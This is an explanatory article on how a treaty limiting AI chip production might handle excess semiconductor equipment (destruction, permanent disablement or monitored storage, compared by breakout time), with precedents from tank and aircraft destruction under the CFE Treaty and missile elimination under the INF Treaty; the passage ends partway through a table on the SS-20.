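# Verified destruction or permanent disablement of excess semiconductor manufacturing equipment

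## Excess chipmaking equipment and the three ways to deal with it

Excess semiconductor manufacturing equipment is machinery for making computer chips that a state owns but may not use under an agreement limiting chip production. No such agreement is in force. The idea comes from research on how governments might restrain the most powerful AI systems. Developers train those systems on thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them, so inspectors checking a cap on production would have few places to watch. The cap would also leave the parties with idle machines.

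A party to a treaty could destroy its excess chipmaking equipment, disable it permanently, or store it under inspection. The choice affects how soon the party could resume making forbidden chips if it left the treaty, and how sure its rivals could be before then that it had not already resumed. No country has yet destroyed chipmaking tools under such a treaty, so most of the practical evidence comes from tanks, missiles, chemical plants and nuclear facilities.

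### What the tools do, and how some become excess

A chip factory, or fab, builds each chip on a silicon wafer as a stack of patterned layers. For a typical layer, a deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, and a scanner projects an image of the circuit pattern onto it. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the film. An etcher then removes those parts, usually with a plasma in a vacuum chamber, which leaves the pattern in the film. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

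A fab needs deposition tools, scanners and etchers, and would stop if it lost any one of the three. The deposition tool puts down a film, the scanner prints a pattern in the resist on top, and the etcher cuts that pattern into the film. At the margin, however, the tools can partly substitute for one another, which affects which of them an agreement should count. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength gives a coarser image. A fab can make up some of the difference by splitting one fine pattern over several exposures, with extra rounds of deposition and etching in between, though this takes longer and spoils more wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, consider it almost certain that China's several hundred DUV scanners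 can produce millions of advanced logic dies in 2026 (a die is the piece of wafer that becomes one chip), for Huawei to package into AI accelerators. An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would leave all of that capacity in place, along with the etchers and deposition tools that the multiple-exposure method relies on most heavily.

Under a limit, a party's excess tools are those it owns beyond what it needs for permitted production and maintenance cover. For example, if a party owns sixty scanners of one model, uses fifteen for permitted production, and needs another five as cover for maintenance, forty are excess. The party has to calculate the excess separately for each kind of tool, because different chips use the tools in different proportions.

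The harder question is what counts as permitted production, which negotiators would have to settle before they could count the excess tools. Nearly all of this equipment is dual-use, so the same scanner can print an AI accelerator one day and a phone processor the next. The finished chips are easier to tell apart than the machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. If an agreement limited only AI chips, a fab owner might fill the spare hours with phone processors and declare hardly any excess. If it limited all advanced wafers, the surplus would be large.

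### Three options and three breakout times

Destruction means physically damaging an item so badly that rebuilding it is no easier than making a new one. A scanner with a wrecked frame but intact optics would not count as destroyed, because a party could put the optics into another frame.

Permanent disablement means removing or ruining selected parts so that the tool cannot work again without replacements the party cannot readily get. It makes sense only for critical modules, which are parts that the tool needs to work and that few suppliers can make, such as a scanner's projection optics. The disablement may not be permanent, because it lasts only as long as the party cannot obtain a replacement module. That depends at least as much on suppliers and export rules as on what inspectors did to the tool.

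Monitored storage leaves the tool intact but idle under seals, cameras or inspection. The owner keeps the tool, and the other parties rely on detecting any use or tampering.

The usual way to compare such options is by breakout time, the time between a party's decision to leave an agreement and its first significant output of forbidden chips. To use a stored tool again, the party must unseal it (U), reinstall it in a fab with its power, gases, cooling and vacuum lines (R), and requalify it (Q), which means running test wafers and adjusting the machine until its output meets the specification again. Wafers then need time to pass through the whole line (W). The breakout time from storage is the sum of these times, U + R + Q + W.

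If the tools have been destroyed, the party must first get new ones. If the fastest way to replace them takes time A, the breakout time is A + R + Q + W. Installation, qualification and the production run appear in both sums, so destruction adds roughly A minus U to the breakout time compared with storage. Cutting a seal takes hours or days, so the added delay is about as long as the party would need to acquire a replacement, and would be very short if a replacement were easy to get.

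None of the published proposals gives measured times for these steps, so the figures here are invented for illustration. If unsealing takes a week, reinstallation and requalification together take six months, and the production run takes three months, stored tools would yield chips a little over nine months after the decision. If the fastest way to get a new tool took eighteen months, destruction would lengthen this to twenty-seven months. The formula is only approximate. A tool sealed in the fab where it used to run needs almost no reinstallation, which shortens breakout only for storage, while a tool that has stood idle for years without servicing may take longer to requalify than a new one. Permanent disablement falls somewhere between storage and destruction. The time to obtain the missing module replaces A, and a repair replaces most of the installation.

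Everything then depends on A, and there are three routes to consider. The simplest is to buy equipment. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, and the council has to weigh the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or withdraw. States outside the agreement face a presumption of denial. On paper, then, a party loses access to suppliers on the day it leaves, but the suppliers' governments might not keep sales blocked. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of export controls from a Washington think tank, puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 per cent, against roughly 16 per cent for the United States, and notes that Japan and the Netherlands could not join a small-group regime on DUV equipment without onerous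 legislative work. These facts concern present export controls, not a treaty that China had signed, but they suggest that blocking purchases would be a burden for the countries able to do it.

A party that cannot buy chipmaking equipment may try to build it, and its chances depend heavily on the tool. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, and considers a new way of making AI chips without today's massive fabs unlikely in the near term. Assessments of China, the obvious test case, disagree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one that places Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography, another that documents domestically produced chips approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third that reports that most analysts think self-sufficiency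 is "years if not decades away". They may disagree partly because they look at different things. A country can be far from building an EUV scanner and already quite good at making chips with the older scanners it has. It can also make its own etchers and deposition tools, as Chinese firms do, long before it can make an advanced scanner.

The third route is secret acquisition, which can mean buying tools through front companies, collecting spare modules before the agreement takes effect, or failing to declare some tools. Nobody can reliably quantify it. It looks hardest for EUV scanners, which come from a single firm that knows where it delivered them, and easiest for older tools that are traded second-hand.

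A party will take the quickest route for each tool, but it needs every kind of tool, so the slowest kind to return determines when the whole fab can run. If the party has no other scanners, it seems that destroying the excess scanners alone might cause most of the delay that destroying everything would. Usually, though, it will have some, because an agreement that permits any advanced production leaves working tools in working fabs. A party that leaves the agreement can immediately use those tools to make forbidden chips, without unsealing, reinstalling or requalifying them. Getting rid of the excess cannot delay that production, but it does limit the volume, so an agreement would have to define how much output counts as "significant" with the permitted fabs in mind.

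Breakout time also has to be considered alongside the rules on withdrawal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends requiring four months' notice, reasoning that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and that signatories should be able to stay ahead of an outsider who suddenly builds one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. Under the invented figures above, if the seals stay on until the notice period ends, a party that followed the withdrawal rules would produce its first chips from stored tools about thirteen months after announcing its withdrawal. If it broke the seals without notice, the other parties would have nine months' warning, provided that the cameras worked and someone was monitoring them. If it had destroyed its excess tools,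 the length of the notice period would matter much less.

### What published proposals would do with surplus tools

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is the fullest text available, though it does not directly address the destruction or disablement of excess chipmaking equipment. Under the draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above a set amount of computation, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and allows chip production to continue under monitoring. Under Article VI, if the agreement's technical body cannot track and monitor a facility, production of AI chips there stops until it can. If a party decommissions or repurposes a monitored plant, paragraph 3 has the technical body coordinate oversight of the process, and the duty to monitor ends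 once the process is satisfactorily completed. Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to cap total annual production of AI chips to prevent a build-up of excess capacity "that could enable rapid breakout".

Article VI does not require parties to destroy any tools. Article V, by contrast, requires them to treat broken and surplus AI chips as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Each case requires approved methods and a certificate, and components may not be salvaged without express permission. A surplus scanner may go unmonitored once its plant closes, because decommissioning ends the monitoring of the plant and the draft does not define decommissioning. Paragraph 4 would still control the scanner's sale or transfer, but it does not clearly apply to a machine that stays in its owner's warehouse. Paragraph 7 is meant to limit production capacity, but it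 caps chip output, so a fab can comply by using its scanners less while keeping all of them.

An annex could fix this. Article VI already extends monitoring to "key inputs" of chip production, and Scher and colleagues count EUV scanners among them. They leave several such annexes for negotiators to write.

In an earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of the same researchers (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) list technical measures that a halt to dangerous AI work might need. One is the verifiable shutdown of fabs, which satellite imagery and electricity monitoring could confirm. They rate its technological readiness high, meaning that no technical hurdle stands in the way, but give only a medium rating to inspecting fabs that keep running. Their most drastic plan, a moratorium on new AI chips, uses this difference. Rival states can easily confirm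 that a large, power-hungry plant is off, so they would not have to judge what a working plant produces, which is much harder. The researchers believe that the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips. But an image of a dark fab doesn't show what tools are inside or whether the owner has shipped them elsewhere. A moratorium of any length would idle thousands of tools at once, and the plan has no provision for them.

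*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the nearest thing to a census of such ideas, has the same gap. It sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories, none of which covers the disposal of chipmaking tools. Two of the proposals include both export controls on fab equipment and caps on chip production, and three include fab inspections. The paper does say that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would strengthen control over fabs. It argues that a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, but that smaller and cruder fabs will become worth hiding as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computation. A scanner that looks like harmless surplus when the parties sign could therefore be a serious concern ten years later, so there is reason to keep count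 of old tools even if nobody destroys them.

Two other proposals call for destruction, though neither singles out surplus tools. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, wants governments to dismantle the compute supply chain, meaning advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. His plan includes compensation for the owners and a programme to stop anyone from starting again. He argues that the essential firms are few and almost entirely in the United States and allied countries, and that the plan becomes less effective each year as chips and know-how spread. The proposal does not make clear where dismantling would stop. Ordinary laptops and phones also need advanced chips, and a plan that kept some factories open to make them would have to separate excess tools from permitted ones.

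Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, has suggested a narrower deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He presents it as a fallback. A well-executed comprehensive deal would probably be better because it would leave the chips available for productive work, but it would be harder to verify. The same reasoning could apply to a deal on scanners.

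AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends Plan A, under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the plan lets computing hardware keep growing and places each side's data centres, fabs and robots where the other side could destroy them if it detected a violation. The fabs have to be included because a side that cheated and kept its fabs could soon replace the data centres it had lost. The fabs would keep running under threat of destruction, which would be carried out in a crisis and perhaps within days.

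No proposal published in 2026 or earlier appears to deal specifically with surplus chipmaking tools, including which ones to destroy, to what standard, and who should witness the destruction.

### Ease of checking against civilian use

The main argument for destruction is that inspectors can check it more easily than they can check restraint. Greenblatt makes this argument about chips, because inspectors can easily establish that a crushed chip is not advancing AI capabilities but would struggle to establish this for a working one. The argument also holds for chipmaking tools, but the size of the advantage depends on the alternative. Destruction is far simpler to verify than permitted use of a scanner, where every batch of wafers might contain something forbidden. The advantage over sealing a scanner is smaller, since a sealed scanner is not printing anything either, and an inspector can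 confirm that with a camera. Destruction does remove the need for continued monitoring, which is useful over decades in which budgets shrink and governments fall out. Still, an international agency could keep up such monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's own account, which lists more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

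Neither method deals with undeclared tools, which matter more when cuts are deep. Suppose a party owns a hundred scanners, hides five, and agrees to keep ten. After destroying the rest of its declared scanners, it holds fifteen, 50 per cent more than the agreement allows. If the agreement let it keep eighty, the same five would hardly matter. Chips are hard to count because factories produce millions of them; published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by as much as 50 per cent. Advanced scanners should be easier to count, because they are few, enormous and traceable to one supplier, while older etchers and deposition tools should be harder.

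One argument against destruction is that the equipment has civilian value. Scher and colleagues write that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others ample time to intervene. They nonetheless prefer monitoring, because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and they do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth losing every AI service that now runs on those chips. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, given how slowly phones and laptops have improved.

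This dispute is about chips and whole industries, and it applies only partly to excess tools. An excess tool by definition has no permitted work to do, so destroying it takes no current service away from anyone. The owner loses future uses: spare parts for the tools still running, room to expand if the cap rises, conversion to a permitted product, and a quick return to full production when the agreement ends. The civilian case for keeping excess scanners is therefore weaker than the case for keeping AI chips, although it is stronger if the parties expect the limits to be temporary.

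Many proposals do expect that. Barnett and colleagues say the design of a halt must consider reversibility once safety is assured. Finke argues that governments will prefer agreements that leave a plausible way out, because their views of AI may change faster than their views on most subjects, and that a signatory that feels trapped becomes more likely to cheat. A government that would agree to store its scanners might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement that required scrapping them. But the quick return to production that reassures a signatory is what its rivals are trying to prevent.

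Starting with storage and moving on to destruction if trust fails may not work. Forethought's criticism of Plan A argues that a world which limits hardware first can always build more later, whereas a world which builds first and then finds that it cannot verify compliance must destroy "loads of data centres and fabs", which people will be very reluctant to do. Destroying surplus tools in storage should meet less resistance, because no one's income depends on running them. But the tools keep much of their value, their owners still have a motive to ask for them back, and the parties will probably have stopped cooperating by the time they most want the tools gone.

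## Tanks and aircraft under the CFE Treaty

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris in November 1990. One of its main aims was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack. It limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: tanks, armoured combat vehicles such as troop carriers, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, for example, and had to get rid of the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, part of a history of the treaty's inspections, puts the Warsaw Pact's surplus at 34,665 items and NATO's at 12,914. Most of NATO's surplus had belonged to East Germany.

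Under the treaty, "reduction" of surplus equipment means destruction, conversion to civilian use or a few minor routes such as display in a museum. Governments had 40 months from July 1992 to complete it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reductions*, they had to dispose of 25 per cent of the surplus in the first 16 months, another 35 per cent in the next year and the remaining 40 per cent in the final year. Under Article VIII of the treaty (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), these shares applied to each category of equipment separately, so a state could not meet its early targets with howitzers and leave all its tanks until the end.

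*The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) counts 47,424 items reduced by 17 November 1995, the day after the deadline: 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured combat vehicles, 9,349 artillery pieces, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. This was 95 per cent of the reductions the parties were required to make. On the same day, *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (Clinton, 1995) put the number of items destroyed at more than 50,000, and *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (Federation of American Scientists, 1996) gives more than 58,000 by the following May. Some countries continued scrapping equipment after the deadline, but a rise of more than 10,000 in six months would be faster than the average pace of the previous 40 months, so the governments probably compiled the figures differently.

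Part of the shortfall came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose successor states had to divide its obligation among themselves. When they exchanged figures in December 1992, the reductions they acknowledged added up to 1,789 fewer tanks than the Soviet Union had been obliged to cut. Fighting in the Caucasus and Moldova had wrecked some of the missing equipment and put some in the hands of irregular forces. Departing Russian troops had also left behind broken vehicles that no government would claim. The obligation to destroy surplus did not work for equipment that no state admitted to owning.

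### What a state had to bring, and what it could keep

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* requires parties to reduce armaments and equipment "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". It then sets out detailed procedures for each category, and a state that properly carries out any one of them has met its obligation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, an official commentary, calls the general requirement critical because parties can use it as a standard when they disagree about whether a state has followed the detailed procedures.

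A state could defeat those procedures by stripping a tank of its valuable parts and cutting up only the shell in front of inspectors. To prevent this, the protocol set presentation standards, which listed the parts an item had to contain when its owner brought it for destruction. A tank had to arrive with its hull, turret and main gun, including the breech and the pivots that hold the gun in the turret. An artillery piece needed its tube and breech. According to the commentary, some guns have replaceable tubes, so an owner who destroyed only the tube could fit a spare to the surviving breech.

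For a combat aircraft, the list includes only the fuselage. Several governments insisted on their right to salvage the wings, and the negotiators conceded. Owners could generally keep any part not on the list, so engines, radios and tracks could be stored as spares.

This makes the treaty's definition of destruction weaker than it first appears. A state that cut up a fighter but kept its wings, engines and electronics had to build only a new fuselage to have an aircraft again. The negotiators presumably accepted this because fuselages and tank hulls are made in large factories and are hard to replace secretly. Rules for destroying a scanner would also have to identify which parts are hard to replace, presumably starting with the optics.

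The protocol also requires a "complete assembly", meaning the listed parts must arrive joined together. Otherwise a state could collect parts from derelict vehicles, present them as a tank and keep a working one. In October 1992, American inspectors at Dąbrowa Górnicza in Poland found 43 T-55 tanks dismantled and stacked, and could not tell whether the parts came from 43 tanks or from a store of spares. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections, the Poles replied that dismantled tanks were easier to transport and broke up better. The Americans recorded an objection, noted the serial numbers of the components, watched the work for three days and confirmed that Poland had destroyed all 43. Poland later presented its tanks assembled.

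American team leaders formally recorded only four such objections in 110 reduction missions, and all four concerned presentation. In one case, at Trenčín in Slovakia in November 1993, ten of 38 troop carriers had no turret, although the photographs the parties had exchanged for that model showed one. The Slovaks explained that the manufacturer had fitted turrets to only one version, and the parties later added the turretless version to the treaty's list of equipment. Inspectors using a presentation standard therefore need an accurate record of every variant to tell a stripped item from one built without the missing part.

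### Cutting up one tank

The protocol allows four ways of destroying a tank: cutting it, blowing it up, crushing it and smashing it with a heavy ball. Most states used cutting torches. Workers had to remove the turret and the special equipment on the chassis that served the weapons, then make the cuts the protocol specified.

1. They disabled the breech, which closes the rear end of the gun. They could either weld the breech block to the surrounding ring in at least two places or cut through one side of the ring.
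2. They cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. A cut near the muzzle might have left a shorter gun that still worked.
3. They cut through one of the gun's two trunnions, the pivots on which it tilts, along with the trunnion's mount in the turret. The turret could then no longer hold a replacement gun.
4. They cut two sections out of the rim of the opening in the hull where the turret sits. Each had to span at least 60 degrees of the circle and measure at least 200 millimetres from its inner edge outwards. A spare turret would have had no complete ring to rest on.
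5. They cut a piece out of each side of the hull so as to remove the final drive openings, where the drive to the tracks passes through the armour.

According to the commentary, the aim is to remove the tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. The position of the cuts seems at least as important as their number. The last three cuts all ruin places where one major part attaches to another, which removes much of the risk from spare parts. Even a state with a warehouse full of guns and turrets could not fit them to the damaged hull and turret. To restore the tank, it would have to rebuild armour plate around precisely shaped openings, which might be harder than building a new hull. The protocol leaves the choice of cutting tool to the owner but fixes the place and size of each cut, so inspectors could check the result with a tape measure.

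Poland preferred to smash its tanks, repeatedly dropping an eight-ton ball until the hull was cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one, a trunnion was disabled, and the gun tube was visibly cracked or bent. The Federation of American Scientists' history describes this method as cheap and efficient, although the pad under the tank needed a special material, which Poland patented, to withstand the blows. Explosives and crushing went unused. Explosive demolition gave poor results in NATO's trials, and crushing required superheating the metal, which cost too much.

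### Why the cuts on aircraft had to miss the joints

A state that chose to cut up a combat aircraft had to divide the fuselage into three parts, with one cut immediately in front of the cockpit and the other through the central wing section. Neither cut could follow an assembly joint, where the manufacturer had fastened two separately built sections together.

Neither the protocol nor the commentary gives a reason for the rule, but it follows from the test that nobody should be able to restore the item. If a fuselage is separated at its joints, the two faces still match, and a competent workshop could fasten them together again. A cut through solid structure severs the skin and the frame behind it, leaving two edges that were not designed to be joined.

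The protocol also requires that any joint in the area of the cut end up in the severed piece. Suppose a state cuts off an aircraft's tail slightly behind the joint that connects it to the centre section. The joint stays on the centre section, so the state can unfasten the remaining stub of tail and attach a spare tail. If the cut is slightly in front of the joint, the joint comes away with the tail, and a spare tail has nothing to attach to. The protocol has the same rule for the tail booms of helicopters, and it requires states to cut the tubes of rocket launchers away from their joints.

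A state could also compress the fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30 per cent, which would distort the whole fuselage, including the joints. Each state could shoot down up to 200 aircraft as target drones. The negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect that method, so they capped the number and required documentary evidence within 90 days.

### Conversion, transfers and the lighter methods of 1993

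The protocol let states convert certain models of surplus vehicle into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines, but only in limited numbers. For tanks, the limit was 5.7 per cent of the number a state had declared it would keep, up to a ceiling of 750, or 150 tanks if that was greater. A state keeping 13,300 tanks, the most the treaty allowed any one country, would have reached the ceiling. The limit for armoured combat vehicles was looser, at 15 per cent and no more than 3,000, again with a minimum allowance of 150.

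Converting a tank began with much of the same damage as destroying one. The owner removed the turret, ruined the gun and its mounting, and cut away the top armour from the front of the hull to the middle of the turret opening. The tank then counted as reduced, even if the owner had not yet turned it into a bulldozer. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule so that it could meet its deadlines. To stop half-finished vehicles from going missing, the negotiators required owners to keep reporting them until the conversion was complete, and to destroy any they decided not to convert.

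Transfers to allies accounted for much more equipment. NATO members passed 2,450 tanks to one another, along with 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. The United States gave away 1,994 tanks and had contractors destroy only 639, all old M-47s.

Turkey took 932 of the transferred American tanks, Greece 671, Spain 311 and Portugal 80. Each state had its own ceiling, so a tank that was surplus in one state could stop being surplus when it was transferred to another. Other governments exported their surplus tanks out of Europe, which Wallner considers consistent with the treaty but morally questionable. A limit on chipmaking tools that counted each party's holdings separately would similarly let parties transfer surplus tools instead of destroying them, unless it also controlled transfers.

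States with a lot of equipment to destroy worried during the negotiations that the agreed methods would be burdensome. At their request, the protocol allows further methods if the Joint Consultative Group, the parties' standing committee in Vienna, approves them. In May 1993 the group accepted a set of easier options for cutting up tanks (Joint Consultative Group, 1993). Workers could sever the gun tube within 200 millimetres of the breech ring instead of 100, or only cut a slot at least 150 millimetres long within a metre of the ring. They could also remove one section from the turret opening instead of two, and remove the final drive opening on only one side of the hull.

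The decision does not mention cost, but less cutting presumably saved time and money. The lighter cuts still damage the gun, its mounting, the turret opening and the drive, so the tank cannot fight without serious repair. That repair is easier because one side of the hull stays whole, but the parties accepted this risk to get the work done.

### Serial numbers, marks and samples

A state had to announce each batch of reductions at least 15 days in advance, naming the site, the equipment and the method. It could not refuse inspectors, who could record the factory serial number of every item before work began or put their own marks on it (*Protocol on Inspection*, Federation of American Scientists). The state kept a register of serial numbers with the dates work on each item started and finished. It had to keep the listed parts available for three days after the announced period ended.

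Inspectors had the right to stay and watch everything for up to 90 days in a single period, but this would have been expensive and rather pointless. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, a team usually arrived at the start, recorded the numbers or applied its marks, perhaps watched one or two items being destroyed, and went home. The same team or another one returned at the end and compared the numbers on the wreckage with the list.

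Inspectors saw only a small sample of the destruction itself, but they could use the serial numbers to check the remains of every item. The remains mattered more, because a correctly severed hull is useless no matter who watched the cutting. Marks gave some protection against an owner who moved a serial number from one vehicle to another. However, the method works only if the wreckage survives until a government that the others trust has seen it.

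Neither condition was met at Trenčín in the autumn of 1993. Major Henry Storey of the US Army led a multinational NATO team there to confirm the destruction of 50 OT-64 troop carriers. When he arrived, he learned that a Hungarian team had already inspected and confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier, on 28 September. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, NATO had no definite proof that Slovakia had destroyed the vehicles, and the countries involved in such cases had scrapped the remains.

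Slovakia does not seem to have broken any rule. The three-day requirement lapses once an inspection of the remains is complete, and the treaty does not say that the inspectors must come from the other alliance. The negotiators had assumed that two hostile blocs would check each other. By 1993 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and Hungary had its own reasons to inspect Slovakia's army. NATO had already met this problem several times, and in January 1993 it had offered eastern governments places on its own teams if they would stop leading inspections of one another. It also agreed to share its database of inspection results. Wallner counts 165 eastern guest inspectors who had joined NATO inspections by the end of the reduction period. A simpler rule would have required the owner to keep the wreckage until every party that wanted to see it had done so.

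### The equipment east of the Urals

The treaty did not apply east of the Urals, and it obliged states to reduce only equipment that was in the treaty area when they signed. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 items of the kinds the treaty covered to bases and depots east of the mountains. This was legal because no treaty yet existed, but it took more equipment out of the area than both alliances together then had to reduce. NATO governments feared that the Soviet Union could quickly bring the equipment back, and several held up ratification.

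On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made a political pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 of these items by the end of 1995: 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces. That was about a quarter of what it had moved. The pledge did not allow on-site inspection, so NATO would have to rely on satellites. The Soviet government promised to do the work where it would be visible to them.

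Russia inherited the pledge and was slow to carry it out. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia would miss it and asked for three more years. By his figures, reported in the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow to Violate Another Arms Control Deadline*, Russia had destroyed 1,141 of the tanks (only 19 per cent), 608 of the armoured vehicles and 2,709 of the artillery pieces, or 31 per cent of the total. Kharchenko blamed a lack of money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he also argued that the equipment posed no threat, because weather and lack of maintenance had made it effectively useless.

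The shortage of money was believable. Belarus had stopped its reductions that February for the same reason, and resumed them only after Germany promised help. The argument about the weather was harder to assess. A satellite image can show that a tank has stood in a field for five years, but not whether its engine would run or how long repairs would take.

At the review conference in May 1996, the other parties accepted much of the Russian case. Russia would leave the weathered tanks and armoured vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, invite foreign experts to examine them at the experts' own expense, and then scrap them. The new deadline was 2000. Wallner describes this as accepting simple decay, under certain conditions, as a method of reduction. Russia's statement also included the phrase "the availability of financial resources". Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of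 the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997) records an understanding that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations, evidently because the parties did not want lack of money to become a general excuse.

Russia was still short of its tank target as 2000 approached, so NATO temporarily let it count up to 2,300 other armoured vehicles towards the total. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia announced in June 2003 that it had dealt with all 6,000 tanks, and that NATO confirmed this. The work took twelve years instead of the four and a half originally pledged.

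A party that expected a limit on chipmaking tools might likewise ship scanners to a country outside the agreement, or to sites that the inspection rules did not cover. Counting the tools each party held on a date before negotiations began would help, if the tools' makers could say where they had delivered them.

### Storage sites, and the tanks that came back

The treaty also allowed parties to keep some equipment in storage. Besides the overall ceilings, it set lower limits on tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery in active units, and a state could hold the difference in what Article X calls designated permanent storage sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, which also covers Article X, says storage was meant to make forces less ready for a surprise attack and to protect the large stocks that the United States kept in Germany for troops who would arrive in a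 crisis.

Each storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates for equipment. It could contain workshops and warehouses but no firing ranges or training areas, and only guards, operating staff and maintenance crews could work there. The owner had to tell the other parties where the site was and how many items of each type it held. It could remove items for repair without notice, up to a limit of ten in each category or 10 per cent of the category's stock at the site, whichever was less. It had to give 42 days' notice of any other removal and normally had to return the equipment within another 42 days. Neither alliance could have more than 550 tanks removed under notice at any one time.

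Article X does not require seals or cameras. A party that obeyed the rules would need six weeks to release its equipment, but one breaking out of the treaty could ignore them and drive the equipment out without waiting. The other parties would learn of it only if an inspector or a satellite happened to observe the removal. In 1996 the parties also agreed to review the rules with a view to letting stored equipment stand alongside active units, which would have removed the physical separation that made the sites easy to monitor.

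Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) treats the whole agreement as defunct. Russia has shown that a large reserve of old tanks can be useful in war. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it took large numbers of Soviet-built tanks out of storage, repaired them and sent them to the front. They included T-62s and even T-54s and T-55s, types that had entered service decades before the treaty. Many of the stored tanks had stood in the open for years. Outside estimates of how many Russia has used and how many remain depend heavily on satellite images of its depots, which do not show what is inside the sheds or which of the visible hulls are beyond repair.

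These are not necessarily the tanks that the Soviet Union moved east of the Urals in 1989 and 1990. Russia had made 6,000 tanks unusable under the 1991 pledge, and its depots also took in equipment from later cuts to the army. But the pledge left most of the 57,000 items untouched, so some of the same vehicles may well have returned to service. Settling this would require serial numbers, which nobody was recording east of the Urals.

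The comparison therefore cannot prove that Kharchenko was wrong about the particular vehicles he described, but it does count against the general claim that a few years of weather and neglect make a tank unusable. Neglect probably made many of the stored tanks slower and more expensive to repair and left others useful only for parts, but a state at war had reason to pay for the work. A scanner has far more delicate parts than a tank and might not survive such neglect, although its owner would also have more reason to store it well. If an agreement accepted decay as a form of disposal, inspectors would have to determine how badly a tool had decayed, which would be much harder than checking for a cut through a hull.

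## Missiles and missile plants under the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whereas the CFE Treaty limited how many tanks and aircraft each state could keep. The two countries had 18 months from 1 June 1988 to eliminate missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to eliminate the rest.

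The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by May 1991, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Harahan counts 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each. The Americans destroyed 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing IAs.

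A limit of zero makes cheating easier to recognise. After the deadline, a single SS-20 anywhere was a violation, whereas showing that a country has one tank too many under a nonzero limit requires counting all its tanks. An agreement on chipmaking tools could rarely set a limit of zero, because most tools have permitted uses, but it could do so for a particular model of scanner.

### Destroying an SS-20 and its launcher

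The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) gives separate instructions for each model of missile and launcher. The instructions for the SS-20 and the vehicle that carried and fired it were as follows.

| Item | What the owner had to do | What the owner could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Missile stages | Blow them up inside the launch canister, or burn them | Nothing |
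| Leftover fuel, nozzles and motor cases | Burn, crush, flatten or blow up | Nothing |
| Front section, with the re-entry vehicles that held the warheads | Crush or flatten | The nuclear devices |
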